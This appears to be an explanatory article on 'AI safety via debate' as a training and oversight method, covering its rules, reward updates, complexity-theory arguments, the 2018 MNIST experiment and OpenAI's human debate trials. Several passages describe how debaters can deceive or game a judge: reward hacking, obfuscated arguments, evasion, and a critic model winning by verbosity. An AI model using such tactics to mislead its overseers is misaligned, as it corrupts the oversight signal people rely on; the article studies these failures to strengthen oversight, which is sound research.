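# Debate as a training signal for AI: human and machine debaters before a judge

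## The debate game and the training data it yields

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems. Two debaters argue about a question, a judge decides who won, and developers use that decision to change how a model behaves. The debaters and the judge can each be a person or a language model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement of the work, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), described the method as "a way to get a training signal for complex goals".

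### Why ask for a verdict on an argument

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Then people, or other models in their place, rate its answers, and the developers train it to produce answers that get high ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is a book-length introduction to the second stage. This stage depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one.

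People can't reliably judge a lot of the work a model might do. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can label a photograph themselves, so a model can simply copy them. Most people couldn't steer a robot with strange controls through a backflip, but they can recognise one, so they can still rate the attempt. On the hardest tasks, raters won't notice the flaws in an answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) explains why this happens so often: quick judgements are biased, a malpractice case may call for both medical and legal knowledge, and designing the best transit system takes more computation than a person can do. A model trained on ratings of such work learns to produce answers that look right to the rater.

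Proponents of debate hope that following an argument takes less skill than coming up with it. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday destination. One debater recommends Alaska. The other recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who had never thought about passports can now choose between the two destinations. OpenAI compared the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses.

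*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) has some of the newest evidence on whether real people can do this. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar development in science or technology, saw a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants went through *consultancy*, the usual comparison condition, in which one debater argues to the judge with no opponent. Their accuracy showed no real change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

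That is encouraging for debate, though 57.6% on a two-way choice is much closer to chance than to reliable supervision. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Model judges gave mixed results in the same study. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Irving and Askell had warned that debate might make a good judge better and a biased judge worse. If so, the quality of the training data depends on which kind of judge the developers have.

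### The rules

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The debaters then make short speeches up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the full transcript and gives a verdict, either a winner or a probability for each side. Irving and colleagues suggested an instruction for human judges along the lines of "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each debater then receives a reward based on the verdict. All of this happens during training. Afterward, the model can answer the user's question without a debate.

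Debaters can speak in turn or simultaneously. When they take turns, the second speaker can answer the first speaker's finished argument, and one side gets the last word. In simultaneous debate, both write at once and see only what the other said in earlier rounds. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two formats and found no significant difference in judge accuracy, which is how often the verdict matches the known correct answer. Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous speeches anyway, because earlier experiments had shown that judges tended to favour whoever spoke second.

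If the judge gives side A a probability *r* of deserving the win, A receives *r* and B receives 1 − *r*. The two rewards always add up to 1, so one side can gain only if the other loses. This makes debate a constant-sum game, and subtracting a half from each reward would make it zero-sum without changing how anyone should play. The probability can come from several places. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a judge model votes eight times on the same transcript, and if six votes go to one debater, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) instead uses the probability that the judge model assigned to each debater's name.

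A graded verdict gives a losing debater less reason to gamble than a simple win or loss does. Irving and colleagues point out that a Go player who is behind will start a large, reckless fight, because losing by forty points is no worse than losing by two. A debater who is behind might turn to misleading claims for the same reason.

Debate gives the two debaters opposed rewards because the method relies on each having a reason to expose the other's dishonesty. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both behave honestly, but rejected the idea. No one has a definition of honesty to give the judge in advance, so two debaters with a shared interest could agree on a consistent falsehood and both be rewarded for it.

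This game also differs from the "multi-agent debate" of many machine-learning papers because it has a judge. In those papers, several models compare answers and settle on one by consensus or majority vote. The trainers then reward answers that match either the group's answer, as in *Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025), or a known correct answer, as in *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

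### How a verdict changes a model

The simplest way to train a debater is supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate examples. The trainer takes a speech, no matter who wrote it, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the model more likely to write that speech in the same situation.

Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts. The model writes a speech, a reward comes back, and the trainer makes that speech more or less likely depending on the reward. Lambert gives the most basic version, called REINFORCE, in a few lines of code. Written as a formula, the update is:

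θ ← θ + α (r − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and the arrow means that the new weights replace the old ones. The debater reads the text x (the question, its instructions and the transcript so far) and writes the speech y. The term π(y | x) is the probability that the model, with its current weights, writes y after reading x. The gradient ∇, taken with respect to θ, gives the direction in which a small change of the weights raises log π, the logarithm of that probability, fastest. The learning rate α is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The reward is r, and b is a baseline, for instance the average reward in the current batch of debates. The step makes the speech more likely when r is above b and less likely when r is below b.

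The baseline b reduces noise in the updates. Without it, training would raise the probability of every speech with a positive reward, including bad ones, and the model would learn only from differences in the size of these increases. Subtracting a fixed b leaves the average direction of the updates unchanged, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the model's own speeches.

In the holiday debate, side A argues for Bali and side B for Alaska. The judge reads the transcript and gives A 0.75. With a baseline of 0.5, the factor (r − b) is +0.25 for A's speech and −0.25 for B's. In a toy case where each debater has only two possible speeches at that point, both equally likely and each with one adjustable score behind it, a single update with α set to 1 raises the probability of A's speech from 50% to about 56% and lowers that of B's from 50% to about 44%. Real learning rates are far smaller and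 real speeches have vastly more alternatives, so training takes a great many updates.

This calculation doesn't include whether Bali was the better choice, so the update strengthens the winning speech by exactly the same amount even if that speech misled the judge. Over thousands of debates, the model may become very good at exploiting the judge's errors without getting any better at the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Debate's defence against this is the opponent, who gets a higher reward by pointing out the trick.

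In *self-play*, that opponent is a copy of the same model. A single set of weights generates the speeches for both sides, with different instructions for each, and is trained on both rewards. Irving and colleagues liked this because the opponent gets harder to beat as the model improves, and because the two sides stay evenly matched. A much stronger debater might get away with lies that the weaker one can't refute.

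### Five kinds of training data

A trainer who has run the Bali debate can get up to five different things out of it.

1. A verdict for training a judge model. The transcript with "0.75 for A" attached is an example from which another model can learn to predict verdicts. This matters most if the judge was a person. Irving and colleagues expected that nobody could afford enough human hours to judge every debate, and proposed that a trained predictor should judge most of them.
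2. Speeches to imitate. These go into supervised fine-tuning. Imitation doesn't need the verdict, though a trainer can use it to keep only the winning side's speeches.
3. A preference pair, meaning two speeches made at the same point of a debate, with a label for which did better.
4. A reward for each debater, here 0.75 and 0.25, to put into the update above.
5. A label for the answer. "Bali, 0.75" is a judgement about the question itself, and a trainer can use it to teach a model that answers directly and never debates.

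The two speeches in a preference pair must defend the same answer, so the Bali and Alaska speeches can't be paired. To get a pair, the trainer goes back to a point where A was about to speak, has A write a second version of the speech, and runs the rest of the debate again. If the judge gives A 0.60 this time, the first version is better, and training makes it more likely relative to the second. Arnesen and colleagues did this at each of one debater's turns, scoring each speech by the average verdict over all the endings that followed from it. With this method, a debate with two turns per side has four endings and yields three pairs.

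### What each pairing can supply

Which of the five a trainer actually gets depends on who the debaters were.

| | Human–human | Human–machine | Machine–machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict for a judge model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speeches to imitate | Both sides, by people | One side by a person, one by a model | Both sides, by models |
| Preference pair | Only if a person writes two versions of a speech | For the machine's side, but the person may have to reply to both versions | For both sides, at the cost of more computing |
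| Reward for a model that argued | No | For one side | For both sides |
| Label for the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pairings differ most in the fourth row. Reinforcement learning of the kind described above needs *on-policy data*, text produced by the model being trained, because the update assumes that the model generated the speech y. A human debate also ends with a score of 0.75 to 0.25, but no model made the speeches, so there is no model to reward. A trainer could still use these scores in the formula, but lowering the probability of a losing human speech mostly teaches the model to avoid something it was never going to write, without correcting the flaws in its own speeches.

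Human–human debates can still supply good speeches to imitate and verdicts for training a judge model. Arnesen and colleagues used earlier human transcripts for both purposes, but what a judge learns from such transcripts may not carry over perfectly to debates between models. Their trained judge at first decided in favor of their single-sided model debaters only 36% of the time. They suspected that this was because the speakers in its training transcripts were people or GPT-4-Turbo, and the new debaters' arguments were either weaker or in a style unfamiliar to the judge.

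In a human–machine debate, only the machine's speeches are on-policy, so each debate yields reinforcement learning data for just one side, even though a person has to spend time on every speech for the other. The person's speeches can still be used for imitation learning. The rewards are also harder to interpret when the opponents are unequal, since a machine can win just because it faced a weak debater.

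Machine–machine debates supply on-policy data for both sides only if the model being trained is the one that argued. Arnesen and colleagues also trained their model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to imitate debates between copies of GPT-4. For the Llama model, those debates were no more on-policy than the human ones. Even a model's own speeches become off-policy as its weights change, so trainers keep generating new ones.

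Cost also favors machine debaters. Irving and Askell proposed human debaters in 2019 because the language models of the time couldn't hold a real debate. ESSEC Metalab calls that use of human experts expensive and inefficient now that any social scientist can get capable AI debaters. Replacing the debaters doesn't reduce the cost of the judge, though. If a person still reads every transcript, human hours limit the number of debates. If a model judges, the method becomes a form of *RLAIF*, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and a trainer can run as many debates as the computing budget allows. The verdicts, and the answer labels that come from them, are then only as reliable as that model's judgment.

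### Who picks the answers

In many experiments, the experimenters assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one. This makes judge accuracy easy to measure. It also avoids a problem that Irving and colleagues noticed with human debaters, who might all prefer to tell the truth, in which case the experiment would provide no evidence about lying. But assigning sides limits what training can achieve. A debater can learn to argue better for whichever answer it receives, and the verdicts may become more accurate, but training never rewards it for choosing a right answer over a wrong one.

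The original rules let the debaters choose which answers to defend. Both can defend the same answer, and Irving and colleagues stress that nobody has to lie. Because the debaters choose, the reward also affects which answers they pick, so it makes sense to measure *answer accuracy*, how often the answer a model proposes is correct, regardless of the judge's verdict. However, two copies of one model will often pick the same answer and have little left to argue about.

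Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested *open debate*, in which one debater defends the answer the model would have given on its own and the opponent has to defend the other. The model's own answer was correct for 88% of questions about a text, 84% of questions without a text and 71% of questions with images, so the opponent usually had to defend the wrong answer. In consultancy, too, the experimenters can either assign the consultant's answer, normally making it wrong half the time, or let the consultant choose. Letting the consultant choose is closer to ordinary training on ratings, where a model gives the answer it prefers and a rater decides whether to believe it.

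Another way to guarantee a disagreement is to have only one answer. A *proposer* gives it, a *critic* assesses or attacks it, and the judge decides whether it is correct. A score of 0.75 is then a judgement on the answer itself, so the same number is both the proposer's reward and the answer's label. In a debate between two rival answers, a score of 0.75 means only that one looked better than the other, and a poor answer can win if its rival is worse.

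The critic's reward can conflict with its instructions. Kenton and colleagues used this design in 2026 and tried two sets of instructions for the critic. One told it to make the strongest case against the solution. The other told it to act as an honest broker, confirming correct solutions and objecting only to real flaws. In both cases the critic's reward was 1 − *r*, where *r* is the score the judge gives the proposer. If the solution is correct, the honest critic says so, and the judge gives the proposer 0.95, the critic gets 0.05. It would have received a higher reward by making the judge doubt the correct solution.

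## The 2018 proposal: machine debaters trained by self-play

Whether a debater does better by being honest depends on how often the opponent fails to expose a lie. Irving and colleagues based their 2018 proposal on the claim that in debate it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". They didn't try to prove this. They expected it to hold for some questions and judges and perhaps fail for others, and thought only experiments could show which.

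Irving and colleagues hoped that, if the claim is true, honesty would win at every *Nash equilibrium* of the game, meaning every pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only its own. They also hoped that self-play would find such an equilibrium and stay near it, and that the resulting models would be about as capable as models trained with no safety measures. Most of their theory is about whether honest play wins, and they offered much less on whether training would find it.

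### One line of argument for a whole tree

The complete case for Alaska over Bali is a tree of every point on either side, the replies to each point, the replies to those replies, and so on. No judge could read it all, and a debate follows only one path through it. Irving and colleagues argue that one path is enough if both debaters are strong, because each picks the branch that hurts the other most. If the best attack on Alaska fails, the judge doesn't need to hear the weaker ones.

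This leads to some odd rules. If the Alaska debater hears "Bali" and answers "wait, no, Hawaii", it should lose, since it has conceded that Bali beats Alaska. A debater also needs to refute only one of its opponent's points, whereas competitive human debaters lose marks for leaving any point unanswered. Irving and colleagues worried that judges would find this unintuitive. A judge moved by one emotional point might still believe it after the opponent showed that a different point was misleading.

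"AI safety via debate" compares debate to the board game Go. An amateur can't evaluate a professional's opening move, but can watch two professionals finish the game and count the score. The result is evidence about the opening because both players were looking for the strongest replies. A game between beginners would be much weaker evidence, as would a debate between weak debaters.

### The complexity analogy

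To make the tree argument precise, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program H, which reads a statement and returns 1 for true or 0 for false. H must run in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The debaters have unlimited computing power. If both play perfectly, H can settle harder questions when they make more moves.

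| Moves | The answer to question q is yes if | Complexity class | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) = 1 | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | some x gives H(q, x) = 1 | NP | Reinforcement learning with one agent |
| 2 | some x gives H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| n | "some" and "every" alternate n times | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| Growing polynomially with the question | the same, with no fixed n | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

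With no moves, P is the class of questions H can answer alone. With one move, a debater gives H something to check. For example, finding a divisor of a huge number can be hard, but checking a proposed divisor takes one division. NP is the class of questions where H can check a yes answer in this way.

Suppose the judge can compare any two holiday destinations. In a two-move debate, Alice names a destination x, then her opponent, Bob, names a rival y. Alice wins only if the judge prefers x. If x isn't the best destination, Bob can name a better one. With perfect play, the judge therefore finds the best of thousands of destinations by comparing only two. Σ₂P contains the questions with this structure, which ask whether some x beats every y. Each extra move adds another "some" or "every" to the question.

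When the number of moves can grow with the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a turn limit and counting the primes up to a very large number. Numbers of up to n bits give 2ⁿ candidates, and the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite still takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps.

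Debate can settle how many primes are in a range by repeatedly halving the range. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 0 to 15, when there are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 7. Since her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice must split it in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left.

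| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge checks whether 15 is prime, finds that it is 3 × 5, and gives Bob the win. The only other work the judge has had to do is addition. If Alice had said 6 at the start and counted honestly, Bob would have had no false half to pick. For thousand-bit numbers, the debate takes a thousand halvings, while the list of candidates has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries.

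The same method works for a long simulation. Alice states the result and the state at the midpoint, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this until they have narrowed the dispute to one step. The method fails when the steps involve chance, because a dishonest Alice could choose random outcomes that each look plausible but together lead to an extremely improbable result. Irving and colleagues had no natural protocol for this case.

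The judge also has very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a protocol in which one debater writes out an entire computation, the other points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. By the paper's calculation, the judge needs to look at only about 20 bits for an input of a million bits.

### What the analogy leaves out

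Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only". H, the judge in them, has limited computing power but makes no errors, while people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. The researchers thought there must be some level of judging ability above which debate works. They didn't know whether people were already above it, but thought that panels, training or selection of judges might get them there.

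Irving and colleagues were also unsure whether people could follow the debates. They imagined a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long that narrows to a single inference full of terms the judge has never seen. A judge who knows basic logic might still be able to check that inference. They expected the example to leave readers uneasy, and it should, because such a judge could easily miss a hidden flaw in the wording.

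An equally large assumption is that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half is wrong, and for thousand-bit numbers that means counting primes in ranges no computer could search. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a constant number of human judgements, however long the computation. But the debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in steps that careful people could, in principle, check.

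Without that condition, lying can be easier than refuting a lie. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Alice breaks a false claim into many smaller claims, only one of which is false, and neither debater can find out which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates it with a number x that is the product of two large primes. Alice could claim that x has no divisors, split the possible divisors into many ranges, and say that no range contains a divisor of x. Bob can use fast tests to learn that x isn't prime, so he knows she is wrong, but he would have to factor x to show the judge which range claim is false.

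Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, respond by changing the rules. Bob may either dispute one of Alice's smaller claims or win by showing that her argument would collapse if only a few of them were wrong. In their example, Alice says that two thirds of the published papers on a topic support a conclusion, and the conclusion stands if more than half really do. If the conclusion is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by picking a paper at random from those she listed as supporting it. If she had claimed only 50 papers out of 99, one mistake would overturn the majority, and Bob could win by pointing that out.

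Under these rules, honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But the rules only help with questions that have a robust argument of this kind. Alice's argument about divisors doesn't qualify, since a single false range overturns it. Bob's chance of catching a lie also shrinks with every layer of smaller claims. If his chance is one in four at each layer, it falls to one in 64 per debate with three layers, so the debate has to be run many times.

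None of this shows that a model can learn the winning strategy. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier theorists assumed the debaters already knew how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters have to learn this from the verdicts. The paper constructs a case in which opposed debaters can give the wrong answer half the time forever, while two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

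Lechner and colleagues also find that the judge's errors can multiply. For any number d above 1, they construct problems that cooperating debaters can learn with at most d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge gets k verdicts wrong, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to d times k. These are worst cases built for the proofs, so they don't predict how a particular language model will train, but they give reason to doubt that a small rate of bad verdicts guarantees an equally small rate of bad answers.

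### The design for training

The 2018 design combines self-play with a human judge. At the start of training, each debater only has to beat an opponent that argues more or less at random. Models had already become strong players from such a start in Go, chess and the video game Dota 2, where the rules determine the winner.

In debate a person decides who wins, and a model trained to predict human verdicts was meant to save that person's time. People judge some of the debates, the model learns from their decisions, and its predictions then provide the reward for most of the rest. Christiano had earlier worked on the same technique for other tasks, such as teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip.

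Irving and colleagues thought the predictor could be less capable than the debaters and need less data, since they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Researchers can check how well the predictor matches people's judgments by showing both the same debates. They would have to repeat this check throughout training, because the debaters' style changes and a predictor that matched people's judgments on earlier debates may not do so on later ones.

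Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could also learn from human speeches, then improve on them through self-play. Debate grew out of their work on *amplification*, which relies on human demonstrations too. In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, a model answers those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns from the result.

Judges would need instructions for questions that nobody can answer. If they always preferred a definite answer, training would teach the model to bluff. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance, but only if it can defend that admission against its opponent. For instance, a debater might argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to rank, and its opponent would try to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. Irving and colleagues warned that debate becomes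 useless if debaters can win on every question by answering "we can't know".

During training, a model that acts in the world would need a debate about each action. Once in use, it would need no debates, and neither would a model that answers questions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras planned in their 2023 design to keep the opponent after training. A second model would check each answer without human involvement, and the system would accept the answer unless that model found a flaw. This gives some protection against bad answers on new questions, but it requires a debate every time someone uses the system.

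### The MNIST experiment

In 2018 language models couldn't argue well enough for anyone to try this with real debates, so OpenAI tested the game on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The debaters saw a whole image, while the judge saw only a few pixels. Irving and colleagues explain that the image stood for a body of information too large for a judge to take in, and each revealed pixel stood for one point in an argument. They also played a version in which people argued in words about photographs of cats and dogs.

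The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues trained in advance to recognise digits from six randomly chosen non-black pixels. It identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. A second judge, trained on four pixels, identified 48.2%. The researchers kept both judges fixed during the debates because training a judge alongside the debaters would have required the correct answers during the game, and debate is meant to work without them.

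One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time, three each in the longer game and two each in the shorter one. They could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them. In the main version, the liar had to name its digit before the first move, and the debater whose digit got the higher score from the judge won.

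| | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar not committed to a digit | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar committed to a digit | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The debate rows show how often the honest debater won. An uncommitted liar won if the judge's best guess was any wrong digit, so it could start by making a 5 look like an 8 and finish by making it look like a 3. A committed liar had to argue for one false digit throughout, but the researchers played out all nine false digits for every image and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded.

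Commitment also made the judge's task easier, because the judge had to choose between two digits instead of ten. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of holding the liar to one digit. The comparison with random pixels is also imperfect, because players who could see the whole image chose every pixel in the debates, and half of those pixels came from a player trying to help the judge. Consultancy, in which a single player is assigned the true digit half of the time, would have been a better test of what an opponent adds.

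When the liar won, it had usually claimed an 8 or a 9. The judge was especially easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected this was because the rules didn't let debaters reveal black pixels. Otherwise, an honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 needs a white one. A model trained on these verdicts might have learned to answer 8 or 9 too often.

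The debaters in this experiment were not trained models. They chose their pixels by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible continuations and spends more of its time on the promising ones. The search ran 10,000 of these simulations before each move and could query the judge freely. This approximated perfect play against a known judge, so the experiment was a fair test of whether honesty could win. It couldn't show whether a debater trained on the judge's verdicts would learn that honesty wins, and in 2018 nobody had evidence on that.

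### The authors' worries about the signal

Irving and colleagues listed many ways the verdicts could mislead training. One was a mismatch in strength between the debaters, which self-play was meant to prevent. They also suggested letting each debater read the other's activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes before its output) from earlier turns. This would make deliberate lies very easy to discover, though the debater who found one would still have to convince the judge of it. Equal ability may not make the debate fair if one side has the harder job. In the example with the product of two primes, Bob is as capable as Alice but still can't refute her.

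Speaking order can give one of two identical models an advantage. In the MNIST experiments with six pixels and a committed liar, the honest debater won 90.4% of games when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. With four pixels and an uncommitted liar, the gap was much wider, at 68.4% against 51.0%. "AI Safety via Debate" proposes either simultaneous speeches or a second debate on each question with the order reversed, though the second debate would double the judge's reading. It also considers giving the disadvantaged side extra points, as Go players do, but this requires a judge who can give graded scores.

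Training could also cycle. Both debaters might learn to be honest and to expose lies, then lose the skill of exposing lies because there are none left to expose. One of them could then start lying again and win for a while. A common precaution is to make the model play against older versions of itself, so that it keeps meeting opponents that lie. The first version of the Go program AlphaGo did this, but later versions worked without it. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guaranteed stable self-play, for debate or for other games, and left the question to experiments. Eight years later, Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling in their training run.

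Finally, Irving and colleagues conceded that training a superhuman AI to be convincing "sounds dangerous". They argued that reward hacking is a risk in ordinary reinforcement learning too, and that debate at least has an opponent to catch it. They also wanted to keep statements short, because they expected that manipulating a person would then take several statements, giving the opponent time to warn the judge. But the opponent can also manipulate the judge. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge favoured, until the researchers imposed a word limit.

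## People in the debaters' seats: OpenAI's human debates, 2018 to 2020

The MNIST experiment did not involve a person following an argument in words, which was the part of debate its designers were least sure about. When OpenAI announced *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* in February 2019, it warned that some problems might appear only when debaters discuss a complicated question about values, and that the models of the time might be too weak to reveal them. Irving and Askell therefore proposed that people play the machines' part. Two people would debate, a third would judge, and researchers would later apply the lessons to machine debaters. Software designers use a similar method called "Wizard of Oz", in which a hidden person plays the part of a computer system.

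These experiments were meant to answer the question, "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" This is hard to test because it requires finding the winning strategy. If honest debaters beat a few randomly chosen liars, the liars may just have been bad at lying, whereas a model in training would keep searching for lies that work. Irving and Askell suggested letting debaters practise against each other and keeping the ones who win most. Even then, the debaters might miss a better way of lying.

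They also guessed that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and makes those below it judge worse, though the threshold might vary by question. They hoped to find or train "superjudges", because the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found amateur "superforecasters" who predicted world events better than many professionals.

### Choosing a question to debate

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists nine properties that a debate task should have. The last two are desirable but not essential.

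| Property | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The experimenters know the true answer | They can't tell whether the judge was right |
| The false answer is plausible | The honest debater wins even with a poor judge |
| The debaters know more than the judge | Asking the judge directly would do just as well |
| A full proof is too long for the debate | One debater can write out the proof and ignore the other |
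| The judge can check some facts | It's like debating a coin toss that the judge didn't see |
| Liars don't give themselves away | A judge catches human liars by their voice or slow replies, which wouldn't work on a machine |
| There are enough questions, judges and debaters | Chance could explain the result |
| The task involves a known bias | The experiment can't show whether debate weakens or strengthens that bias |
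| The task is realistic | The result may not apply to science, mathematics or ethics |

Some of these requirements conflict. Questions with a known answer often have no plausible false one, and experts who know enough to debate a hard question may have little practice arguing for a false answer, because their careers have trained them to tell the truth.

### One pixel or one sentence

In OpenAI's first human debates, the debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that was hidden from the judge. One debater told the truth about the animal and the other lied. They could talk to the judge and draw rectangles on the photograph, but the judge saw only the rectangles. Each debater could also reveal one pixel, the only evidence in the game that couldn't be a lie.

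In one example, the photograph showed a puppy. The honest debater drew a rectangle around its floppy ear, and the liar drew one around a part of the same ear that looked like a cat's pointed ear. The honest debater replied that part of the head should then be visible next to it, but there was only brick there. The liar said the ear was sticking out from behind the bricks. The honest debater answered that the edge of the bricks should then cross a certain small rectangle, but that rectangle was all one colour. The liar resigned. Being able to reveal a pixel matters even if nobody does it, because a debater who hears a false claim about a pixel can reveal that pixel and win.

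The honest debater usually won in informal play, but Irving and Askell didn't trust the result. A judge could ask both debaters to name as many details of the picture as they could in 15 seconds. This is easy for an honest debater, but most people can't invent consistent details that fast. A machine might be able to, so tests with human liars could make debate look safer than it would be with machines.

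OpenAI staff also tried debates between experts, with a layperson as judge. One was about whether PP and BPP, two classes of problems for computers that make random choices, are probably equal. The debaters could point to a snippet of a mathematical definition on Wikipedia, but not to any page that answered the question. They hardly interacted with the layperson because they wanted other judges to be able to follow the debate from a written transcript alone. The layperson misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest debater could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding but never learned of it.

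For the next debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout and then showed the finished transcript to several other people. The debaters argued about how fast a quantum computer can find inputs that make a logical circuit output "true". The liar claimed to have a fast algorithm, while the honest debater said the time needed almost certainly grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

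They ended up arguing about whether a set of probabilities had to add up to 1. A quantum computer gives each possible state a number called an amplitude, whose square is the probability of that state. The liar's algorithm subtracted a small amount from one amplitude and added the same amount to another. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and the honest one chose a sentence saying that the probabilities must add up to 1. Amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, for example, give probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64. Moving 0.1 from the larger amplitude to the smaller makes both 0.7, and the probabilities then add up to 0.98. The liar answered that the algorithm rescales the amplitudes after each step. The honest debater replied that the laws of physics also apply before the rescaling, and the debate reached its limit.

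Every judge identified the liar. A layperson can check that sum without understanding quantum computing, which is how debate is supposed to work. But this was a single debate on a question with no proven answer, and Irving and Askell offered the transcript only as an illustration. Their fix also had a drawback, because a judge who talks to the debaters can notice signs of lying that have nothing to do with the argument.

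### Physics puzzles before lay judges

A team at OpenAI ran debates more regularly in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, published by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues in February 2020, describes what they tried. Most of their questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a careful grasp of concepts but little calculation. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. The team dropped a question about slinky springs because nobody could explain how the springs behaved in videos.

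At first, the debaters exchanged free-form statements of up to 350 characters, and workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk judged the transcripts. The researchers planned to compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with the accuracy of their guesses before reading anything, and with their accuracy after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong, a simple form of consultancy. The workers rushed, and the researchers then brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably.

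After this, the team stopped looking for small improvements over a baseline and instead wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes for each debate. This is a sensible standard for a training signal, because if honesty had only a small average advantage, some lies would still work and a model would learn to use them in training.

In free-form debates, liars often won by evading questions. One honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The liar pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Liars also won by breaking the problem down in a misleading way and then making claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer.

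Careful reading doesn't solve this. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Barnes described a listener who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake and, unlike them, doesn't know which accusation to look into.

The team's new rules therefore let the debaters narrow the dispute. Both wrote at the same time, supporting their positions with two to four claims in no more than 250 characters. Each then objected to parts of the other's argument. A debater could accept an objection or challenge it, and one challenged objection became the topic of the next round. The judge decided only the last round, and whoever won it won the debate.

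Liars found ways around these rules too, and *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, listed the fixes in December 2020. A liar could keep steering the debate back to the same point forever, so debaters now had to give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can do this several times, expose it and win the points back, while a liar facing a sound argument gives up points without finding a mistake. If a liar made only true claims that together gave a false impression, the honest debater could make that impression the topic of the next round.

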